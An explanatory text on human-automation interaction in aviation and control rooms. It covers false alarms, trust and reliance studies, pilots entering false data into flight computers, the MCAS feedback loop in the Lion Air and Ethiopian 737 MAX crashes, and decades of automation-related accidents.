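### Do false alarms always do harm?

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found that a moderate number of false alarms can be useful. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target with a joystick while an imperfect alert helped them watch a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert missed dangers as often as it gave false alarms. In the other, a lower alert threshold produced four false alarms for every miss.

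With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. A likely reason is that they could safely ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms, because alerts that often miss dangers seem to be harmful.

But danger was common in their experiment. With the ordinary two-state alert, 46 of every 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 72 percent of alarms (42 of 58) were true even with the lower threshold. The result supports tolerating some false alarms, but it is weak evidence about an alarm that is right 2 percent of the time. In some air traffic control systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false.

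Operators' beliefs about an alarm also affect how they respond to it. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. An organisation could instead give its operators accurate information about how often alarms are true and how much harm a missed one can cause.

A crash on Guam shows how false alarms can lead an organisation to disable a warning. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radar system at Guam could warn controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low. According to the NTSB's accident report, the FAA had blocked these warnings in almost all the airspace around the airport because too many of them were false.

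The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the approach, but listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor. A warning would have given the controller about a minute to alert the crew, though nobody can know whether the crew would have reacted in time. Other people had already decided to block the warnings for everyone who worked there, rather than the controller on duty learning to ignore them. The false warnings were a real problem, but the blocked area was so large that true warnings were lost too.

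### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

Operators can also reject automation that controls a process, as the paper-mill workers did. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between automatic and manual control. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave three functions to automatic controllers or control them by hand. As the researchers introduced faults, participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

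*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments. A fault's effect on trust was largest at first and shrank roughly exponentially over several trials. For instance, if a fault lowered trust by 20 points and half the effect remained after each trial, trust would still be down 10 points after one more trial and 5 after two.

People tended to choose manual control when their confidence in themselves was high and their trust in the automation was low, and to choose automation in the opposite case. A drop in trust therefore affects people differently. In a study of car navigation, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could use their own knowledge instead, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

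Lee's statistical model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. In words, it has roughly this form:

Use now = carry-over from earlier use + effect of trust and self-confidence + the person's general bias

These high percentages do not measure the influence of trust alone. The model also includes each person's general preference for manual or automatic control. People also tend to continue with whatever they were doing, so a model that predicted only that might already do fairly well. The third experiment gave better support, because the model also described people's choices under different faults.

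Trust did not fully recover when the controllers became reliable again. One reason may be that someone controlling a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done, so early failures can have a lasting effect. By contrast, when a system only highlights possible targets on a screen, the operator can keep comparing its suggestions with his own judgement. Early failures also mattered in other experiments, where people trusted automation less if it started out unreliable and improved than if it started out reliable and got worse.

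Distrust takes operators' attention away from other work even when they leave the automation on. In Lee's fourth experiment, people checked controllers more often when they did not trust them. This extra checking can be worthwhile if the controller really is unreliable. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it, so people did not come to distrust automation in general.

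### Seeing errors and hearing them explained

A few visible errors can make people distrust a machine that is usually right. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. Students at first considered the aids trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing them make errors, they distrusted even the reliable ones.

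High expectations may explain part of this. A single error disproves the belief that a machine is perfect, but it hardly changes the view of someone who expected the machine to fail one time in ten. The kind of error may matter too. A student who sees an aid miss an obvious soldier may conclude that it is useless. Its overall record is a better basis for judging it, since it may find many soldiers that he would have missed.

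Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored trust and increased reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust, as in the team's 2002 study. A user who is told that "shadows can look like a person" knows what kind of mistake to expect. To decide whether to rely on the aid, he also needs to know how often the mistake happens and whether it is likely in the current picture.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment that tracked changes in trust one decision at a time. Seventy-five people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials they gave an answer, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. Their ratings depended on whether their own answers were right as well as whether the aid was. Trust fell more after an error by the aid if the final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a correct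 recommendation if the person's first answer had been wrong.

Two people can see the same machine perform equally well and trust it to different degrees. Skilled users benefit less from correct advice because they often already know the answer. This could make them slow to value an aid that would help with the few cases they get wrong.

However, people do not always abandon automation after they see it fail. Wickens and Colcombe cite research in which people kept depending on diagnostic automation that was less than about 75 percent reliable, although they would have done better to ignore it. Differences in workload might explain the contrast with Dzindolet's students, because someone with several tasks has more reason to accept a poor aid than someone who only has to examine a slide. The studies do not settle whether this explanation is correct.

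### Does stated trust predict use?

If trust guides reliance, how much people say they trust a system should predict how they use it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US military aviators. Each completed four trials of a computer-based flight task with four subtasks, all of which they could hand over to automation. The automation was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others.

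The aviators filled in questionnaires about their general inclination to trust technology and their trust in this system. General inclination predicted trust in the system, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Neither measure predicted how much they used the automation (all p-values above 0.48). The aviators more often switched on the automation themselves for tracking a target and managing resources, and they were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was high.

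This is a useful warning, but 17 people are too few to show that trust has no influence. If each person contributed one trust score and one measure of use, the correlation would have to be about 0.48 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The results also conflict less with Lee's than they seem to. Lee followed how the same people's trust changed as faults came and went, and took their self-confidence into account. Ranes and colleagues asked whether people who reported more trust used the automation more. An aviator could report little trust in the system as a whole and still hand over tracking because he was busy. To find out whether staff use an AI assistant, an organisation would therefore do better to record when they use it than to survey their trust in it.

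In the aviators' trials, each additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. This suggests that the aviators could have gained by using it more, although they may have switched it on when it helped most. Ranes and colleagues found no reduction in how hard the aviators felt they were working, and people may see little reason to use automation that does not make the work feel easier.

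### When distrust is justified

Much distrust of automation is reasonable. A driver who turns off a warning that is wrong 49 times in 50 has learned from experience, and a pilot who flies by hand because the computer takes too long to program may have chosen the faster method. A researcher has to show that the automation would have helped before calling either choice disuse.

The comparison must include the time it takes to use the aid. Suppose an operator is right in 85 cases out of 100 and an aid in 90, so following the aid would avoid five errors. If consulting it takes a minute each time, the operator spends 100 minutes to avoid five errors, or 20 minutes for each. He is better off without the aid if an error takes ten minutes to fix, but he should use it if an error could injure somebody.

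Averages can also hide good judgement. Suppose the same aid answers 100 cases and the operator overrules it in ten, correcting six wrong answers but replacing four right ones with wrong ones. A study that counted only the good advice he rejected would record four failures. Yet his distrust raises the number of correct answers from the aid's 90 to 92.

A study therefore needs to record how well the person and the aid each do alone, and what happens when they disagree. It should also record what the person could have known at the time. Someone who rejects an excellent new aid after three early errors may have been unlucky in the cases he saw.

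Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, separate three reasons for a bad choice, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| Reason | Example of disuse | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not recognise that there is a choice. | A nurse does not know that the monitor can plot a trend. | Training, or a more visible control |
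| The operator misjudges how well each option works. | A driver remembers two wrong turns and forgets hundreds of right ones. | A record of results with and without the automation |
| The operator knowingly chooses the worse option. | An inspector ignores an aid he knows is better because he prefers to do the job himself. | Changes to incentives or to the job |

A 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See provides the clearest evidence that people misjudge their options. The automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour, so it was exactly as good as they were, yet they had more confidence in themselves. A difference in accuracy could not explain their preference for manual control. That preference did not reduce accuracy, but it would have if the automation had been slightly better.

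Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Displays can show how the automation has performed in different conditions, and reveal intermediate results that an operator can check. Simpler automation that performs slightly less well may sometimes be the best choice. Suppose operators working by hand are right 80 percent of the time. A complex aid is right 95 percent of the time, but they find it baffling and use it in only half the cases, chosen at random, so overall they are right 87.5 percent of the time. They would do better with a simpler aid that is right 90 percent of the time and that they always use.

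## How the two misunderstandings reinforce each other

When a machine misreads a person or situation and acts on the error, the person sees the effect but not the reason. Rather than switch the machine off, people often push against it or change what they tell it, and their response becomes its next input. If the machine's rules give that response the wrong meaning, its next action is wrong too, and the person has even less chance of working out what is going on.

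This loop occurred at Nagoya, where the first officer pushed on the control wheel and the autopilot applied more and more opposing trim. A milder version may occur in conversations with AI assistants, where Shaikh and colleagues found that one misunderstanding tended to be followed by another.

Correcting either misunderstanding should in principle stop the loop. A person who knows why the machine acted can choose a response it will interpret correctly, and a machine that interprets the response correctly will stop. But the person may have only seconds to find that response, and sometimes the design provides none that works.

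### Entering false data to get the right result

Workarounds also reinforce the two misunderstandings, but more slowly. Australia's air accident investigator, BASI, surveyed airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region for its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that they sometimes had to "trick" the flight computer by entering false data. For instance, a pilot might enter 240 knots to make the aircraft hold 250.

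Of the pilots who described a workaround, 69 percent wanted an accurate descent. The most common method was to change the end point of the descent or the computer's target height and distance. Others entered a false speed or a wind that wasn't in the forecast.

Suppose the computer calculates a descent that starts too late. The pilot enters an end point five miles before the real one, and the aircraft now follows a sensible path. If a controller then changes the route, the computer recalculates the descent using the false end point. The result may surprise a pilot who has forgotten the trick, or a colleague who never knew about it. A quarter of respondents said they did not always know what the other pilot was doing with the automation.

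The false entry also hides the original problem, because the computer treats it like any other entry. BASI found that many workarounds had become a kind of standard practice but were not covered by the airlines' official procedures. Designers who relied on the official procedures would have had no reason to improve the descent function.

Only about a quarter of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it. The 42 percent includes anyone who sometimes used a workaround, so it does not measure how often pilots used workarounds or how often the workarounds caused trouble.

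Some workarounds let people adapt to a machine without entering false data. Leaving a holding pattern took several keystrokes on the flight computer, so some Sydney controllers first gave crews a heading, then told them to fly direct to the next point once they were on their way.

### Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, describes how the crew and software called MCAS worked against each other.

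Boeing added the MCAS software because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser at the tail to lower the nose. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like earlier 737s that pilots of those aircraft would need no simulator training, and neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS.

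Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the measured angle of attack was still too high. Acting again made sense if the pilots had used the switches to restore the trim completely, as Boeing assumed they would. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot might be raising it.

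Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that a crew would respond within three seconds. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one by trimming. In the simulator, Boeing tested a false stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed.

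### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The aircraft's left sensor, which mechanics had installed the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. The errors then accumulated on both sides:

| Local time | What happened | What the automation got wrong | What the crew did not know or misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:20 | The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. | It represented the aircraft as close to a stall. | They had no display of the sensor readings and could not tell which instruments to believe. |
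| 6:22 | The flaps came up and MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain pulled back within two. | It did not treat his pull as a reason to stop. | They did not know that MCAS existed. |
| 6:25 to 6:30 | MCAS activated 21 times. Each time, the crew trimmed the nose back up. | It treated each use of the switches as the end of one episode and then started another. | They looked for an airspeed problem and did not recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault with its own emergency procedure. |
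| 6:30 | The captain asked the first officer to take over. | None of its inputs reflected the change of pilot. | The captain did not mention how much he had been trimming. |
| 6:31 | The first officer trimmed briefly and pulled harder and harder. The aircraft dived into the sea. | A one-second press of the switches reset MCAS just as a long one did. | The first officer did not trim enough. When he said the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered that it was OK. |

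Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react was nearly right the first time, since the captain reacted in under two seconds. But he reacted to the weight of the column, so he pulled back on it, and used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for ten seconds.

The crew had temporarily stopped MCAS by extending the flaps again at 6:22. They raised them about two and a half minutes later, and the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of it. Apparently they had not connected the flaps with the trim.

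The recorded durations help to explain why the captain kept control and the first officer lost it. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second. The pilots' switches were slower with the flaps up. In one correction, eight seconds of trimming moved it by 1.6 degrees, or 0.2 a second. At these rates:

Seconds of trimming needed = seconds of MCAS × 0.27 ÷ 0.2

Adding up the entries in KNKT's account of the flight gives these approximate totals, where a lower final setting means that the trim was pushing the nose further down:

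| | MCAS trimmed down | Trimming needed to undo it | Pilots trimmed up | Final setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 6:25 to 6:31 | 96 seconds | 130 seconds | 125 seconds | 5.4 |
| After 6:31 | 24 seconds | 32 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.3 |

The captain was almost exactly keeping pace with MCAS. Each correction kept the aircraft flying but also reset MCAS, which allowed the fault to return. If the pilots had not touched the trim switches, MCAS would not have reset, but they would have had to keep pulling against the trim it had already applied.

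The loop also kept the pilots from understanding it. The first officer took almost four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, while controllers kept sending new headings. One step required the pilots to compare airspeeds while the aircraft was steady and in trim, but MCAS kept it from staying that way.

### A crew that stopped it, and one that could not

The evening before, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, long enough for about 15 activations at the later flight's average rate. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain decided that the stabiliser was running away and cut off its electric power, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

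This captain did not know about MCAS either. His explanation was incomplete, but it happened to lead him to the right response, which broke the loop. He never learned what he had stopped, and his entry in the maintenance log left out both the shaking column and the runaway stabiliser. In a separate report, he wrote that the speed trim system, an older function he did know about, was running the wrong way. The crew had also returned the cutoff switches to normal after landing. As with the false entries in the flight computer, the next crew had almost no sign of the remedy that had worked.

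After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that stressed the runaway-stabiliser procedure. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar sensor fault. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left sensor went wrong ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The captain's airspeed reading dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and the guidance bar on his display moved to ten degrees below the horizon.

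This crew did use the cutoff switches, but then could not trim by hand. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) explains that the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to turn the manual wheel. The remaining option was to restore electric power to the trim, which also brought back MCAS. Knowing the procedure let the second crew interrupt the loop, but it did not give them a way to recover. The two accidents killed 346 people in all.

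### Wrong about the world or wrong about the person

Dekker and Woods see the MAX accidents as examples of a general danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1950. A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it can do the right thing for a situation that does not exist. Such a machine is *wrong*, and it is also *strong* if it has the authority to act on its error and *silent* if people cannot easily see what it is doing and will do next. Norman also complained about this lack of feedback. Dekker and Woods add that such a machine is often difficult to redirect.

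They consider this risk inescapable wherever automation has a lot of authority in a changing environment. Engineers should therefore plan from the start for the machine to be wrong, and give supervisors a way to notice and correct it. The two accidents they discuss illustrate the danger but cannot show how common it is. They base their claim that the danger is growing on incidents in fields as different as stock trading and drug infusion.

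Being wrong about the world is different from misunderstanding the person, and MCAS did both. Because of a faulty sensor reading, it treated a normally flying aircraft as one with its nose too high. Its rules also treated a brief press of the trim switches as a sign that the trim was right again, and gave no meaning to a pull on the column. If the sensor reading had been correct, the error about the pilots would have stayed hidden. The faulty reading might have caused only a short dip of the nose if MCAS had represented the pilots better.

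One could reply that the pilot is part of the machine's world, so the second error is only a special case of the first. That is true, but the two need different repairs. A second sensor can reveal a false angle of attack, but it cannot reveal what a pilot means by pulling. The changes that Boeing announced after the Lion Air investigation address both errors, as well as the pilots' own lack of knowledge:

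| Change | What it corrects |
|---|---|
| MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. | The automation's error about the aircraft |
| It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. | The automation's error about the pilots |
| Boeing updates the manuals and training. | The pilots' missing knowledge of the automation |

Boeing said the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That is plausible for this loop, but it gives little reason to expect protection from loops that start with a different false reading in another system. Dekker and Woods worry about those other loops.

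### What a machine would need to be a team member

Twenty years earlier, Woods had worked on what it would take for people and machines to coordinate better. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues began with what people need in order to work together. Partners have to agree, at least tacitly, to cooperate. Beyond that, three requirements matter most here:

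- **Common ground.** The partners share the knowledge and assumptions that the work depends on, and repair them when they come apart.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each can anticipate what the other will do.
- **Directability.** Each can change what the other is doing as circumstances and priorities change.

On Lion Air 610, the crew and MCAS had no common ground about the sensor. The pilots could not predict software they had never heard of, and its designers had predicted the pilots' behaviour badly. The pilots could redirect MCAS for only five seconds at a time unless they used the cutoff switches.

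The two human pilots also had trouble with common ground. When the captain handed over control, he did not tell the first officer that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim, and KNKT thinks this may have contributed to the loss of control. On the previous flight, by contrast, the third pilot had noticed that something was wrong and said so. The requirements therefore describe what good colleagues do, and sharing a cockpit does not guarantee that people will meet them.

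The word "teammate" may mislead people, as Shneiderman warned. Someone who hears it may expect the machine to notice that they are struggling, or to care whether the flight succeeds. MCAS had no input that could have indicated that a pilot was struggling. If the word leads people to expect such help, they may check the machine less.

Labels can change how people treat advice, as the AI label did in the game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. But that experiment didn't compare the labels "teammate" and "tool", so it supports the worry only indirectly.

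Defenders of the idea can point out that designers can use the requirements without using the word. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, asks how to make automation "an effective crewmember" and answers by setting out what pilots should understand about the autopilot's state and behaviour. That is a specification for a display, and no one has to believe that the autopilot has intentions to use it.

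The evidence that meeting the requirements would prevent accidents is also indirect, because it comes largely from accidents in which the requirements were not met. Analysts who already know the outcome can nearly always find some missing common ground. Directability has the strongest support from the MAX, because if the control column had stopped the trim, the captain's first reaction would have been the right one. A designer can build directability into a tool as easily as into a teammate.

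### Can such an accident belong to one side?

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, looked for a definition of automation failure that was neither too narrow nor too broad. A narrow one counts only cases in which the automation stops working, and so leaves out MCAS, which did what its software told it to. A very broad one counts every bad outcome involving a machine, and then the term distinguishes nothing. They proposed a taxonomy of mechanisms, meaning recognisable ways in which people and machines work badly or work badly together. Lion Air 610 fits at least three of its four groups:

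| Group | Typical mechanism | On Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses power or a function. | MCAS itself kept working. |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as intended, but on bad data or outside the conditions it suits. | MCAS acted on a false sensor reading. |
| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | The automation has hidden modes, or the design divides authority badly. | Pulling the column no longer stopped the trim. |
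| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone activates the wrong function, or training is inadequate. | Pilots had received no information about MCAS. |

The taxonomy classifies mechanisms but does not identify which of them caused an accident. Endsley considered this a weakness. Skraaning and Jamieson did this deliberately, because they wanted a list that researchers could use to design realistic experiments, and they distrusted accounts that trace an accident through a single chain of causes.

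Other commentators doubted that the failure belongs to the automation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the boundaries of the system expand. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, attributes failures to a system of several people and machines. Mumaw attributes many of them to the interface, since automation can work as designed and still mislead the crew.

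The cause of a problem may hardly matter to the people in the cockpit. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) points out that operators see any wrong behaviour or loss of support as a failure of the automation, regardless of where it began. The cause does matter to whoever has to make the repair, because a bad sensor, a bad rule for interpreting the pilot and a missing page in the manual are usually the responsibility of different departments, or even different companies.

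The Lion Air crash can't be blamed on one side, because it took errors on both, as well as some that don't fit neatly on either. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. The misaligned sensor came from a repair shop in Florida, and the mechanics who installed it did not detect the fault. Removing any one of several errors might have prevented the crash, so it would make little sense to divide the blame into percentages.

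The individual misunderstandings are easier to assign to the person or the machine, though doing so doesn't settle whether either deserves blame. For each step, one can ask what the machine represented, what the person believed, and whether each was false. Both were false each time the captain released the trim switches. He believed he had dealt with a heavy control column, and MCAS treated the trim as restored.

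Experiments have seldom recreated such situations. Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to sort the failures in studies of automated driving, and found only two studies with a systemic failure, in which the automation works as intended but is still wrong. Most of the others used an unexpected or hidden mode. Researchers therefore know much more about how drivers respond to a single surprise than about what happens when their response causes another.

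## What has been reported since the 1970s, and what has improved

Almost half a century before the 737 MAX crashes, an airliner flew into a Florida swamp because its autopilot had stopped holding altitude and nobody in the cockpit had noticed. Investigators have since described similar events in aircraft, ships and control rooms, and recently in partly automated cars. Flying has still become much safer over that time. These reports are good evidence that people continue to misunderstand automation in much the same ways, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

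### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light for the nose wheel did not come on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), both bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and turned to the light. The first officer removed its cover, which jammed when he tried to put it back, and the captain sent the second officer below the cockpit to look at the wheel.

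The autopilot of this Lockheed L-1011 could hold an altitude, but pushing or pulling the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force turned this off. The autopilot then stayed on but held only the angle of the nose, which a pilot could change with light pressure on the column. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the column by accident almost five minutes before the crash, as he turned to speak to the second officer. One or both pilots later reduced engine power, and the aircraft began to sink.

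A half-second chime sounded when the plane was 250 feet too low, but nobody reacted. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were "comin' along". He knew the radar sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, and the crew's calm reply reassured him. Seconds before impact, the captain said, "Hey, what's happening here?" The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died later of their injuries.

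The L-1011 had an autopilot disconnect warning, but losing altitude hold did not trigger it. Instead, a light went out and a label disappeared from the pilots' panels. The NTSB blamed the crew for not monitoring their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. It also warned that crews were relying more on automation as it became more dependable. Eastern did not let its pilots fly in the mode the autopilot had switched to, and the NTSB thought this rule might have kept them from understanding that mode.

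### Early warnings from researchers

In 1976 a researcher named Edwards listed six problems with how companies automated aircraft. Gawron (2019) notes in *Automation in Aviation* that Edwards examined designs rather than accident data. One problem was a tendency to automate whatever was possible, whether or not it was desirable. Others were unclear ideas about how people and machines should work together and too little sharing of data on human performance. The following year Edwards asked what would happen to the skills of pilots who seldom flew by hand, and whether they would fly worse when an equipment failure suddenly forced them to take over.

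Airline pilots interviewed in 1979 mentioned inadequate monitoring and a preoccupation with minor mechanical problems, both of which had contributed to the crash of Eastern 401. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) weighed the promises of automation against its problems. According to Gawron, the problems they listed included errors caused by automation, mistakes in setting it up, false alarms and the loss of manual skill. They also listed seven advantages, including less fatigue and fewer small errors, but saw some reason to believe that cockpit automation had already passed its best point.

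Similar problems occurred in control rooms. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed that the valve had received a command to close, but nothing showed whether it had closed. The operators cut back the emergency water supply because they did not realise that the reactor was losing water.

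### The A300 upset and its successors

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was descending towards Miami with its autothrottle on. This device adjusts engine power to hold a selected speed. To descend faster, the crew pulled the power levers back beyond the autothrottle's limit, a common technique on the A300. When they levelled off at 16,000 feet, they thought the autothrottle was holding 210 knots, but recorder data showed that it was no longer engaged, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998). The aircraft lost 30 to 40 knots, stalled, rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet before the crew recovered.

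Sheridan and Nadler pair this event with Eastern 401, and the official documents support the comparison:

| | Eastern 401, 1972 | American 903, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. | The autothrottle was holding 210 knots. |
| What the automation was doing | It held only the angle of the nose. | It had stopped controlling engine power. |
| Likely trigger | An accidental push on the control column | Unknown, though the crew had moved the power levers by hand |
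| Signs of the change | A light went out and a label disappeared. | A green label gave way to an amber one, and three green bars went out. |
| Later warning | A half-second chime | A stall warning |
| Outcome | 101 deaths | One serious and one minor injury |

The A300 crew had 14,000 more feet in which to recover, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome. As with Eastern 401, the official cause was crew error. According to the finding reproduced on the website NTSB Reports (1997), the crew failed to maintain airspeed and to recover properly from the stall, and their misuse of the autothrottle contributed. In its earlier letter, the NTSB had criticised the design because signs such as an amber label do not command attention.

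The letter also describes a problem with the A300's main flight displays. The computers behind them treated a roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data and reset themselves, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The pilots lost the displays for two or three seconds when, in the first officer's words, the situation was "at its gravest".

The NTSB mentioned the Boeing 777 as one of the better designs. When its autothrottle disconnects, an alert sounds until a pilot acknowledges it. Yet in July 2013, a 777 approaching San Francisco struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots below its selected speed, and three people died. Strauch explains that after the crew reduced thrust by hand, the autothrottle entered a mode that no longer controlled speed. Only a small visual cue, with no sound, marked the change.

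An alert for disconnection therefore does not warn a crew of every loss of automatic control. Sheridan and Nadler present the persistent disconnect alerts now found on most autopilots as a response to accidents like Eastern 401, but the autopilot on that flight never disconnected. It lost one function and kept performing the others, much as the 777's autothrottle did 40 years later.

Strauch lists two more accidents in which crews failed to notice that the autothrottle was not holding the right speed. In 1984, a DC-10 landed about 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway. In 2009, a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed. Unlike the A300 and the 777, these aircraft had faulty autothrottles. The repetition still surprised Strauch, because airlines and regulators read accident reports widely and usually change training or procedures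 in response.

Similar misunderstandings continued outside aviation. Officers on a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. The second mate, who took over from them without knowing about the settings, steered by hand and made the swings worse, until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. In 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and set off alarms in a distant control room. For more than 17 hours, the operators blamed the alarms on a harmless break in the flow. They twice restarted the pumps to correct it, which forced more oil out of the rupture.

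### What the 2013 working group counted

Individual accidents show that a problem still exists, but not how common it is. Sheridan and Nadler's larger collection summarizes 38 failures, although their abstract gives the total as 37 accidents. Twenty of the summaries involve aircraft, and some have little to do with automation, such as the one on the confusing "butterfly ballot" in Florida's 2000 election. The collection supports lessons about design, but the cases are too varied and too deliberately selected to estimate how often such failures occur.

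A US working group went further in PARC/CAST (2013). A rulemaking committee (PARC) and a safety team (CAST) had set up the group, whose members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, and included Sarter and Woods. They were updating a 1996 review in which the FAA had warned, as Learmount reported, that the weaknesses it had found could lead to more accidents without action soon.

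The group read the final reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, along with 734 incident reports that US pilots and controllers had submitted voluntarily between 2001 and 2007. It also used summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had sat in the cockpit. For the accidents, it gave these shares:

| What investigators had found | Share of accidents | Approximate number out of 26 |
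|---|---|---|
| Pilots selected the wrong mode or failed to engage one. | 27% | 7 |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation. | About a quarter | 6 or 7 |
| Reliance on automation reduced situation awareness. | Over 50% | At least 14 |
| Pilots were out of the control loop. | Over 50% | At least 14 |

One accident can count in several rows. The 27 percent also covers only part of "mode confusion", because the group had separate categories for mode changes that pilots had not commanded and for not knowing which mode was active. A case like the 777's could fall into one of those categories even if nobody had selected a wrong mode.

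The percentages apply only to accidents in which control of the flight path or the aircraft's energy played a part, not to all airline accidents. Because the group chose only accidents of this kind, problems with flight automation were bound to appear often. The sample was also small. Seven cases out of 26, even in a random sample, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14 to 46 percent. A similar set from another decade would have to differ greatly before anyone could call the difference a trend.

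Observers' notes from ordinary flights supported the concern about mode confusion. During climb and descent, a crew's handling of modes was a factor in more than 40 percent of the cases where observers rated its use of automation as poor or marginal. Calling out and cross-checking each mode did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews that avoided it had worked out beforehand what the automation would do and briefed each other in more detail than procedures required.

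Pilots also still learned much of the system on the job. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61 percent reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system in their first six months on their current aircraft. Only 25 percent felt they had been adequately prepared.

The 2013 findings have clear counterparts in the early warnings:

| Problem | Reported between 1976 and 1980 | Reported in 2013 |
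|---|---|---|
| Fading manual skill | Edwards asked what occasional practice would do to pilots' skills. | The group found weaknesses in manual flying, including recovery from stalls. |
| Sudden takeover | Edwards asked whether pilots would fly worse after an unexpected takeover. | Pilots sometimes handled the aircraft badly after taking over from automation. |
| Errors in setting up the automation | Wiener and Curry listed them among the problems. | Pilots continued to make errors when programming the flight management system. |
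| Design led by technology | Edwards saw a tendency to automate whatever was possible. | The group called for research on interfaces that fit pilots' tasks instead of the machine's. |

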